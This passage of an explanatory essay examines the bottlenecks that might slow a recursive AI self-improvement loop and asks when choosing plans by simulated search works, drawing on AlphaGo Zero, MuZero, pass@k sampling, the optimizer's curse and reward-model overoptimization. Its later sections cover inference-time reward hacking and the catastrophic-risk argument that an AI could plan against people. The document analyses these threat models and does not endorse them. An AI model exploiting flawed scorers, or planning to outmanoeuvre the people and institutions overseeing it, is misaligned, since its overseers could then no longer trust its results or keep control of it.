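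The figure of 352 is a very long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and LSTMs might have done better with more tuning. The finding that gains grow with scale is more reliable than the exact number. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold.

Measured progress also depends on the point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all have the same improvement. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as one. Part of the past growth in A, the efficiency term in the Jones equation, may therefore come from companies buying more chips rather than researchers finding new ideas.

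This could stop a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a milder case, in which algorithms improve half as fast when training compute stays constant. That would halve the return to research, from 1.25 to about 0.63 in the accelerating case. Forethought accepts that this slowdown could very plausibly block a software-only intelligence explosion.

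Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies kept buying more chips, which may have led their researchers to find algorithms that work best at large scale. If the supply stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. This seems reasonable, but no one knows how many such algorithms exist.

Dependence on scale also makes it harder to choose among the 1,000 changes in the earlier example. Suppose change 17 doubles efficiency at any size, while change 18 increases it by only 20% in the miniature run but would make the full-size run ten times as efficient. A ranking based on miniature runs puts change 17 first, so the company never finds out how good change 18 is.

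### Running out of good data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress" (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). If he is right, self-improvement may slow down once developers have made most of the easy improvements to their data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They trained small models using different combinations of training recipes and public data sets from between 2019 and 2025, then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both made it only about 15 times as efficient, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give, so the gains overlap.

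These results may not hold for the largest models. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements to the recipes mattered mainly because they made it possible to train much larger models, which this test can't detect.

Still, most of the data sets were different selections from the same huge collection of web pages, and developers can only filter a fixed collection so well. Artificial data might add to the collection, but Patel and Han didn't test how well that works. But they also pass on the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements to data were the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error, so this part of progress might speed up when AI does the research.

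Forethought argues that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Better algorithms need less data to reach the same ability, so progress in software doesn't require ever more data. Data quality is a more serious problem. Today, companies can pay experts for demonstrations or have AI reproduce software that people have already built. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist.

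AI may also be worse at using methods it invents than methods people have written about. Current models learned about the Transformer from a huge number of papers, tutorials and programs, which won't exist for a replacement that AI invents. AI could write its own tutorials and practice problems, but that would take time and compute. Forethought would be surprised if these problems together made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

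One argument is that each new generation faces about the same handicap, so every step takes longer by the same proportion and progress still accelerates. For example, if steps of 12, 10 and 8 months each take 50% longer, they become 18, 15 and 12 months. But if the handicap grows, so that the first step is unchanged, the second takes 1.5 times as long and the third 2.25 times, the steps take 12, 15 and 18 months, and progress slows down. There is little evidence on how the handicap changes, because no AI has yet had to learn mainly from discoveries made by other AIs.

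A lack of training data could also delay the start of the loop. Forethought thinks this is plausible because there is much more data on writing code than on deciding which research questions are worth pursuing. If training on one kind of research task doesn't help much with others, companies may have to create practice material for nearly every part of the job.

### The work that people still do

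Suppose AI takes over 80% of research work and does it ten times as fast, while people do the remaining 20% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 days of AI work and 20 days of human work. It finishes in 28 days, so the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time at all, the people would still need 20 days, so the project could never go more than 5 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole speeds up by

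1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With p at 80%, doubling the AI's speed raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to only 4.2. Increasing the AI's share from 80% to 95% at the original speed raises it to 6.9. Once AI is fast, progress depends mostly on whether it can take over the remaining tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest these may be the ones that need research taste, such as judging which problems are worth working on.

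The human part may not stay at 20 days either. If agents write ten times as many changes and a person has to review each one, people will have more work. A company could have people review only the most important changes and let AI check the rest, but then it relies on the AI reviewer to catch serious mistakes.

The same limit applies to ordinary software development. If coding is 40% of the work behind each release, tripling coding speed allows only about 36% more releases. The amount of code can therefore be a poor guide to how much finished software a team produces.

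As long as people keep doing 20% of the work, AI can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 5. This limit stops the acceleration if AI never learns to do that part, but only delays it if each new model can do a bit more of it.

### Growth spurts

The same arithmetic applies to the parts of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both start out using equal amounts of compute, making the improvable process 9 times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient. Improving it without limit would only double the system's efficiency. A 1% improvement to that process makes the whole system 0.5% more efficient at the start, but only 0.1% more efficient once the process is 9 times as efficient.

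AI may quickly improve the parts of a system that are easy to test, so the whole system improves faster and faster for a while. Then the neglected parts take up most of the time and computing power, and progress slows until AI learns to improve them too. A single component can also approach its own limit. For example, a piece of chip code that already runs at half its maximum possible speed can at most become twice as fast.

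Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take more to test. If they are right, even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. Rapid progress in one year would be weak evidence about the next, unless it were also clear which parts had improved and how much more they could improve.

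### Better at AI research, but at what else?

Recursive self-improvement needs only the narrow abilities that help with AI research, so AI could keep getting better at improving AI without getting much better at managing a factory or treating patients. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this can happen if each improvement to the algorithms helps broader abilities less than the last, perhaps because companies lack data on how people do those jobs.

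They think that in the near term, an acceleration in narrow abilities alone is more likely than one that includes broad abilities. A narrow acceleration could still have large effects, since mathematics and most kinds of software are also easy to check. Progress could later spread to broader abilities, for example if AI found a way for models to learn efficiently on the job.

Forethought argues that an AI that is very good at AI research could design a method that learns a new job from about as much experience as a person needs. In the same way, the learning method behind AlphaZero can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. A thousand people recording their work for four months would supply over 300 years of experience. On this basis, Forethought guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

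The chess example shows that a learning method can work in more than one domain, but many jobs lack the clear rules and quick, reliable scores of chess and Go. Forethought also recognises that companies may refuse to share their data, which often gives them an edge over competitors. It expects competition to weaken this resistance, but a year is a short time for thousands of companies to agree on terms.

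### Power, money and politics

Even if AI could do all the research, companies would still need electricity, money and permission to build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. Spending on AI also can't grow faster than the economy forever, so companies may eventually be unable to pay for the next increase in computing power unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

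These limits directly affect the loops that depend on building more chips. They matter less to a loop that improves software on existing chips, unless better algorithms need ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. In that case, a power shortage could also slow software progress. Governments could restrict training or deployment as well. Restricting deployment would reduce the revenue that pays for more chips, but wouldn't by itself stop a company from using its best model to build the next one.

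## Where does searching through simulated options work best?

According to the plan-search argument, an AI could simulate many plans and then carry out the best one. Most of the evidence for this comes from board games, because a program can try a move on an imaginary board, look at the replies and then undo the move. Even in board games, a program can't try everything, so it needs a way to choose which moves to look at. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, gives the number of possible positions as about 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi (Japanese chess).

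### How a tree search divides its time

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of the tree, and each branch is a possible move. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, the program stores several numbers for every move it has considered. N is the number of simulations that have gone through the move. Q is the average value of the positions they reached, which here means the estimated chance of winning. P is a neural network's first guess at how good the move is, before any search. Each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

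Q + c × P × √(total N) / (1 + N)

where c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit. Suppose a player has three possible moves, c is 1, and the search has run nine simulations:

| Move | N | Q | P | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
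| B | 2 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The tenth simulation tries B. It continues down the tree, using the same rule to pick the opponent's best replies, until it reaches a position the search hasn't visited before. Suppose the network estimates the chance of winning there at 0.30. B's average drops to 0.50 and its sum to 0.74, while A's sum rises slightly to 0.77, so the next simulation goes back to A. The search can still return to C, because C's second term grows with the total number of simulations. If A and B both stay at 0.50, C gets another try after about 45 simulations.

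When the search ends, AlphaGo Zero chooses its move according to the visit counts. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest average value, Q, because one lucky evaluation can give a rarely visited move the best average. A move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played simulated games to the end, using fast, crude rules to choose the moves. AlphaGo Zero replaces these rollouts with the network's estimate of a position's value. The network therefore narrows the search because its move probabilities, P, focus it on a few plausible moves, and its value estimate lets each simulation stop before the game ends.

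### Learning from the search

The network starts with random weights and learns from games that the program plays against itself. The program runs 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Training adjusts the network so that P moves closer to each move's share of the search's visits, and the estimated values move closer to the actual results of the games. If B received 900 of the 1,600 visits, for example, training would raise its P from 0.3 towards 0.56. The next search would reach B sooner and have more simulations left for the positions that follow it.

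This is a small self-improvement loop, because a better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better training examples for the network. The rules of Go decide who won each game, and the program can't change them, so the loop has a fixed and accurate evaluator. Its progress still doesn't accelerate forever. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes AlphaGo Zero's training as bursts of rapid improvement followed by plateaus.

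Silver and colleagues also trained a network to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within a day. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

### How much does the search contribute?

Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and tested it with and without search. The program's Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played whichever move its network ranked highest. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Taken literally, these ratings imply that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the program with search.

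The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144. So search during play doesn't explain the whole difference between a weak player and a superhuman one. But the network was strong partly because it had learned from the results of millions of searches.

DeepMind next applied the same method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game chess match in which AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program, and drew the other 72. AlphaZero looked at 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish scored positions with a formula that people had designed and tuned, which was quick to compute but a cruder guide to which lines were worth following.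 AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating practice games during that time.

The programs have since become more alike. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes how Stockfish added a neural network to its evaluation and kept its very fast search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list with Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on AlphaZero's method, at 3,444. So a large search was still useful even with a good learned evaluation.

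### Searching with a learned simulator

AlphaZero had the rules of each game built in, so it could simulate moves without error. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), instead learned a model of the game from experience and used it to search. The model predicts only which moves are promising, who is likely to win and what reward comes next, because the search doesn't need it to reproduce the board.

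MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, it kept improving as its search time increased to ten seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training. Search helped much less in Atari video games, where the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations and scores fell slightly with longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the learned model was probably less accurate for Atari than for Go.

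If they are right, the simulator's accuracy limits how much extra search can help. MuZero also had to play the real games extensively to learn its model. Its main Atari result took 20 billion frames of play, and a version designed to learn from less experience still used 200 million frames per game.

### Trading search for training

A game-playing program can get stronger by training for longer or by searching for longer before each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes. On a 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. At that rate, searching 512 positions instead of one improves play as much as training with about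 200 times as much compute.

Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training. His explanation for why it needs less at all is that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. But the program has to search again at every move.

Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The odds would be the same if each player drew one random number for each unit of compute and the highest number won. He treats this similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games, but it suggests that more compute might just give a player more strategies to choose from. This explanation assumes that a player can tell which of its strategies is best.

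Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a board two steps larger would need about 49 times as much. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later work by Neumann and Gros found similar gains from compute in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

Search helps even small systems. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network trained for two and a half days on eight graphics chips. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move. Training can also build much of the benefit of search into a network. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a network trained to imitate Stockfish's evaluations reached grandmaster strength without looking ahead. It was still weaker than Stockfish, and its training data came from Stockfish's searches.

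### Hidden cards and other people

Search is harder in poker than in chess or Go, where both players see the whole board. The value of a poker bet depends on what the same player would have done with different cards, so a program can't decide whether to bluff by considering only the hand it holds. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100. The opponent has to pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. A player who bluffs more often than that loses money to opponents who call, but opponents will fold to a player who never bluffs.

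MuZero's method doesn't handle such games, as Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledge. Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017, first computed a rough strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. During play, it worked out the current part of the game in more detail, accounting for every hand each player might hold. Its successor, Pluribus, played against five opponents at once. It looked only a few moves ahead and then allowed the players several ways to continue, because a search that assumes one fixed continuation can settle on a strategy that opponents easily exploit.

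The rules and the deck were still known exactly in both cases, so the programs could practise as much as they liked. The same is true of other games with hidden information, and programs trained by self-play have played some of these well without a tree search at every move. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained to choose moves directly in a strategy game where players can't see the whole map. After a week of training on four graphics chips, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In Stratego, where players arrange their pieces in secret, DeepMind's DeepNash reached third place among human players on an online platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

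In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so success depends on persuading people and predicting what they will do. A program that practises only against copies of itself can become excellent at a style of play that no human uses. Meta's Cicero therefore learned from records of human games. It predicted what the other players would do, planned its moves against those predictions while staying fairly close to human play, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. It scored well above the average human player in an online league.

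Cicero is the closest of these systems to the planner in the catastrophic-risk argument, since its plans had to work on people. But Diplomacy has exact rules, and Cicero could learn how people play from many recorded games. A planner trying to predict how a government would react to something new would have no such records.

### Drawing many answers and keeping one

Language models allow an even simpler kind of search. The model writes many answers to the same problem, and a checker tests whether any of them work. The checker might be a set of tests for a program, or Lean for mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a computer can verify every step.

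If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1−p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

1 − (1−p)^k

With p at 1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts succeed 63% of the time and 500 attempts 99% of the time. The picture is different for a benchmark, where some problems are far harder than others:

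| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

As the number of attempts grows, the chance of solving any one problem rises quite suddenly from near zero to near certainty. The average across problems climbs slowly, by 16 to 25 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, because the sudden rise comes at a different number of attempts for different problems.

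Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found this slow climb in real benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. If the model had had the same 15.9% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have solved 82% of them with ten attempts and practically all with 250. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts. But some models never wrote a correct answer to any of those problems in 10,000 attempts, so a checker had no correct answer to pick out.

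Brown and colleagues also compared prices and found that five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the software problems for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models are now old, but the comparison shows that a weaker model with a good checker can outperform a stronger model without one.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when the slow climb occurs. For a single problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. For the average failure rate across a benchmark to fall only as a power law, k^(−b), the benchmark must contain enough problems with tiny success rates. Specifically, the density of problems with success rate p per attempt must behave like p^(b−1) near p = 0. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would eventually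 only halve the average failure rate.

That makes it risky to predict what more attempts would achieve. A problem with no successes in 100 attempts might have a success rate of 0.1% or of zero, which matters greatly at 10,000 attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that adding more problems doesn't remove this uncertainty. With n attempts per problem, the results don't determine the success rate for more than n attempts without an assumption about the problems with very low success rates.

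### Does training on the winners add new abilities?

Developers also train language models on the answers that a checker accepts, much as AlphaGo Zero learns from its searches. This training may enable a model to solve new problems, or it may only help the model find answers it could already produce in fewer attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the second possibility. The trained models did better than the original models when given a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds.

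Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on one to 60% but lowers the other to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only one. A loop that worked like this would get better at choosing among candidate solutions but would have fewer of them to choose from.

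This finding is still disputed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When only answers with correct reasoning counted, the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) adds that limits on answer length can create or hide a crossover, because the original models write longer answers and are cut off more often.

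Formal proof avoids the problem of lucky guesses because Lean checks the reasoning itself. Progress has been fast. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from an American university mathematics contest, translated into Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists an early model that solved 4 of them with 4,096 attempts per problem, and a later one that solved 86 with 184 attempts. The quality of the candidates evidently mattered far more than their number. More search still helped the strongest systems. Raising the spending limit for one of them, Aleph Prover, from $100 to $400 and then to $1,400 reduced the number of unsolved problems from 172 to 35 and then to 4. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several systems had reportedly solved all 672 by September 2026.

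### The conditions these successes share

In all of these cases, the simulator was exact or close to it. Chess programs have the rules built in, and a proof checker applies the same logic to every proof. Where the simulator was only approximate, as with MuZero in Atari, searching longer eventually stopped helping. In Diplomacy, the uncertain part was what the other players would do, and Cicero needed human data to predict it.

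The score was also clear, since a game has a winner and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) notes that a less reliable checker's errors limit the gain from extra samples, which eventually stop helping. Trials were also safe and fast. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of practice games without any harm, and its 1,600 simulations took less than half a second.

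Finally, a win in the simulation counted as a real win. Lee points out in Understanding AI that a computer that wins at chess has won the real game, even if the board exists only in its memory. Likewise, a proof that Lean accepts is finished and needs no further testing.

The company with 1,000 changes to its training program only partly meets these conditions. Its test suite gives a clear score, but its miniature runs take substantial compute and only approximate full-scale training. Planning to outmanoeuvre a rival company would be even less like chess, because there are no agreed rules, no quick score and no practice games against the real opponent.

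## What goes wrong when the plan with the best simulated score is chosen?

When a simulator is only approximately right, the plan with the highest simulated score usually turns out worse than its score. That plan usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the simulator overrated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each plan would average out to zero over many estimates.

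*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the expected disappointment rises to 1.54. It is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, it is 0.54. This figure comes from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaces the original paper's figure of 0.22.

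The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option. Its true value is no higher than the truly best option's. The difference between estimate and true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the truly best one. This difference averages zero for the truly best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen option.

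### A worked example

Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a standard normal distribution, so the average plan is worth 0 and about one in six is worth more than 1. The simulator scores each plan by adding an independent normal error, with the same standard deviation, to its true value. The table shows the average result when a planner picks the highest-scoring plan.

| Plans compared | Predicted value of the winner | True value of the winner | True value with a perfect simulator |
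|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner is worth half of what the simulator predicts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal values and errors. If both average zero, it is

expected true value = predicted value × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

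Here the two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. If the errors had a third of the variance of the values, the winner would be worth three-quarters of its predicted value.

Search still helps in this example. As the planner compares more plans, the overestimate grows, but the winner's true value also rises, and the winner of a million plans is far better than the winner of a hundred. The optimizer's curse therefore doesn't justify stopping the search, but the planner should expect the winner to fall short of its simulated score.

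But each further gain takes many times more search, because the largest of n normal draws grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). Going from 100 plans to a million takes 10,000 times as many simulations and doesn't quite double the true value of the chosen plan. Searching 1,000 plans with a perfect simulator gives almost as good a result as searching a million with the flawed one, so improving the simulator may take far fewer resources than searching for longer.

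### Rare but enormous errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never huge. About one in 740 is more than three standard deviations too high, and only one in 3.5 million is more than five. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. A simulator's errors might be heavy-tailed if most were small but an occasional bug made a worthless plan score extremely well.

Suppose the simulator is exact, except that one plan in 1,000 triggers a bug. The bug adds a bonus of anywhere from a hundred to many millions of points, unrelated to the plan's merit. If the search includes any such plans, it picks the one with the largest bonus, whose true value is 0 on average. A search of 100 plans has a 90% chance of including none, so the chosen plan's true value averages 2.3. With 1,000 plans, that chance falls to 37% and the average to 1.2. With 10,000 plans, the search almost certainly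 includes a plan that triggers the bug, so the chosen plan is on average no better than one picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write each score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and consider only candidates whose score exceeds some threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of those candidates falls back to the average for all candidates, as if there had been no selection, provided that:

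- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is "subexponential", so that when two independent errors add up to something very large, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. Formally, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must go to zero as t grows, for some p above 1.

More reassuringly, they also proved that the average true value rises without limit as the threshold rises if X is independent of V, X's tail shrinks faster than any exponential (as a normal tail does), and V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

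It matters that the errors keep getting larger. If every bug in the example added exactly 10 points, the winner's average true value would fall from 2.3 with 100 plans to 0.9 with 3,000, then rise to 3.2 with a million. With a million plans, about 1,000 would have the same bonus, and the simulator would rank those correctly against each other.

Nobody knows how heavy the tails of a realistic simulator's errors would be. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers. The scores looked roughly normal in most of their tests, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They sampled at most 30,000 texts at a time, which would usually miss a flaw that affects one text in a million. They therefore also searched directly for text that one of the models would overrate, and found nothing with an enormous score. They warn that later reward models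 could have heavier tails and that, in practice, errors probably aren't independent of true value.

### Why running the simulation again may not help

Averaging n rollouts of the same plan divides the random part of the error, called sampling noise, by √n. It does not reduce model error, which is the simulator's systematic mistakes about that plan.

Suppose half of the error variance in the worked example is sampling noise and half is model error. With 1,000 plans and one rollout each, the winner is worth 2.3. Ten rollouts per plan raise this to 2.60, and a hundred raise it only to 2.64, well short of the 3.2 that a perfect simulator would give. More rollouts can also create false confidence. After a hundred, the variation between them suggests that a plan's average score is accurate to within about 0.07, but the typical model error is ten times as large.

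Some model errors don't affect which plan is chosen. A simulator that overrates every plan by 2 points still ranks them correctly. Smith and Winkler give the example of comparing several ways to develop an oil field, where every estimate depends on the same guess about how much oil there is. Shared errors like this reduce the optimizer's curse. The harm comes from errors that stay the same across rollouts of one plan but differ between plans.

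Language models that grade answers show the same problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used existing verdicts from eight such judges on 500 maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. The judges accepted about half of the wrong answers on average, so if their mistakes had been independent, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the success rate hardly changed.

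The same method did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With 64 candidate answers per question, using nine verdicts instead of one raised success by 4.8 points, apparently because the judges' mistakes were less alike. A planner can't tell in advance whether repeated checks will help, so it has to measure how often they make the same mistake.

### Experiments with learned scores

Gao and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a language model writes many answers and a learned score picks the best. Asking people to judge all the answers would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for human judgement. Smaller reward models learned to imitate its preferences and then chose the best of n answers, and the large one showed how good those choices really were. Gao and colleagues found that the true gain, R, followed

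R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity under the square root, called the KL divergence, measures how far selection moves the answers from what the model would normally write. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. The true gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best number of answers would be about 1,400, and generating more would take more compute and give worse results. The formula was based on experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

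The decline matters because the worked example can't produce one. Gao and colleagues point out that if the errors were independent and normal, the true score would fall short of the predicted score but keep rising with it. Their reward models' errors must therefore have had heavier tails or been connected in some way to the answers that score well.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 answers per question. They varied M, the number of comparisons between answers that the reward model learned from, and chose the best number of answers for each M. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40% when M increases from 600 to 300,000. The exact formula is uncertain, because ln M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, but growth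 in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. They also proved an upper limit on the gain under simplified assumptions. The smaller of two budgets, search and comparison data, sets this limit, so searching harder without collecting more data eventually stops helping.

Those experiments again used a large model in place of people, so they may miss flaws that the large and small models share. But a similar pattern appears on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K first rises and then falls as a reward model chooses among more answers.

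In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) go further and state that the true score can change direction at most once as n grows. That can't hold for every kind of error, since the true score changes direction twice in the example with equal 10-point bonuses. But one rise followed by one fall fits the experiments above, and that pattern would make the best stopping point fairly easy to find.

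### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Test suites, unlike proof checkers, often pass wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the checker passes every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the system submits a random answer from those that pass, Iyengar's formula for its chance of being right after N attempts simplifies to

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p + f(1 − p)

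Here s is the chance that an attempt passes. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but p/s doesn't change. With p = 10% and f = 5%, the chance of success can't exceed 69%, even though a hundred attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer. For a harder problem with p = 1%, the limit is 17%. The same checker is therefore much less reliable on hard problems, where a planner most needs to search.

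Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the ordinary tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which of those worked. Among the accepted programs, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Some weak models could never match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. When a wrong program did harm rather than just failing to help, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero, even ignoring the compute used.

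Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often. On the same problems, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but both can hold because a stronger model's wrong programs can pass more often and still make up a smaller share of all its passing programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. Out of 100 attempts, the weak model produces 90 wrong programs, and 1.5% of them pass, so about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model produces only ten wrong programs, and 31% of them pass, so about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

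### Remedies and what they cost

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, a judgement made beforehand about how good such options usually are. In the worked example this means halving every score. The planner then expects the right amount from the plan it chooses, but it still chooses the same plan because halving every score doesn't change the plans' ranking.

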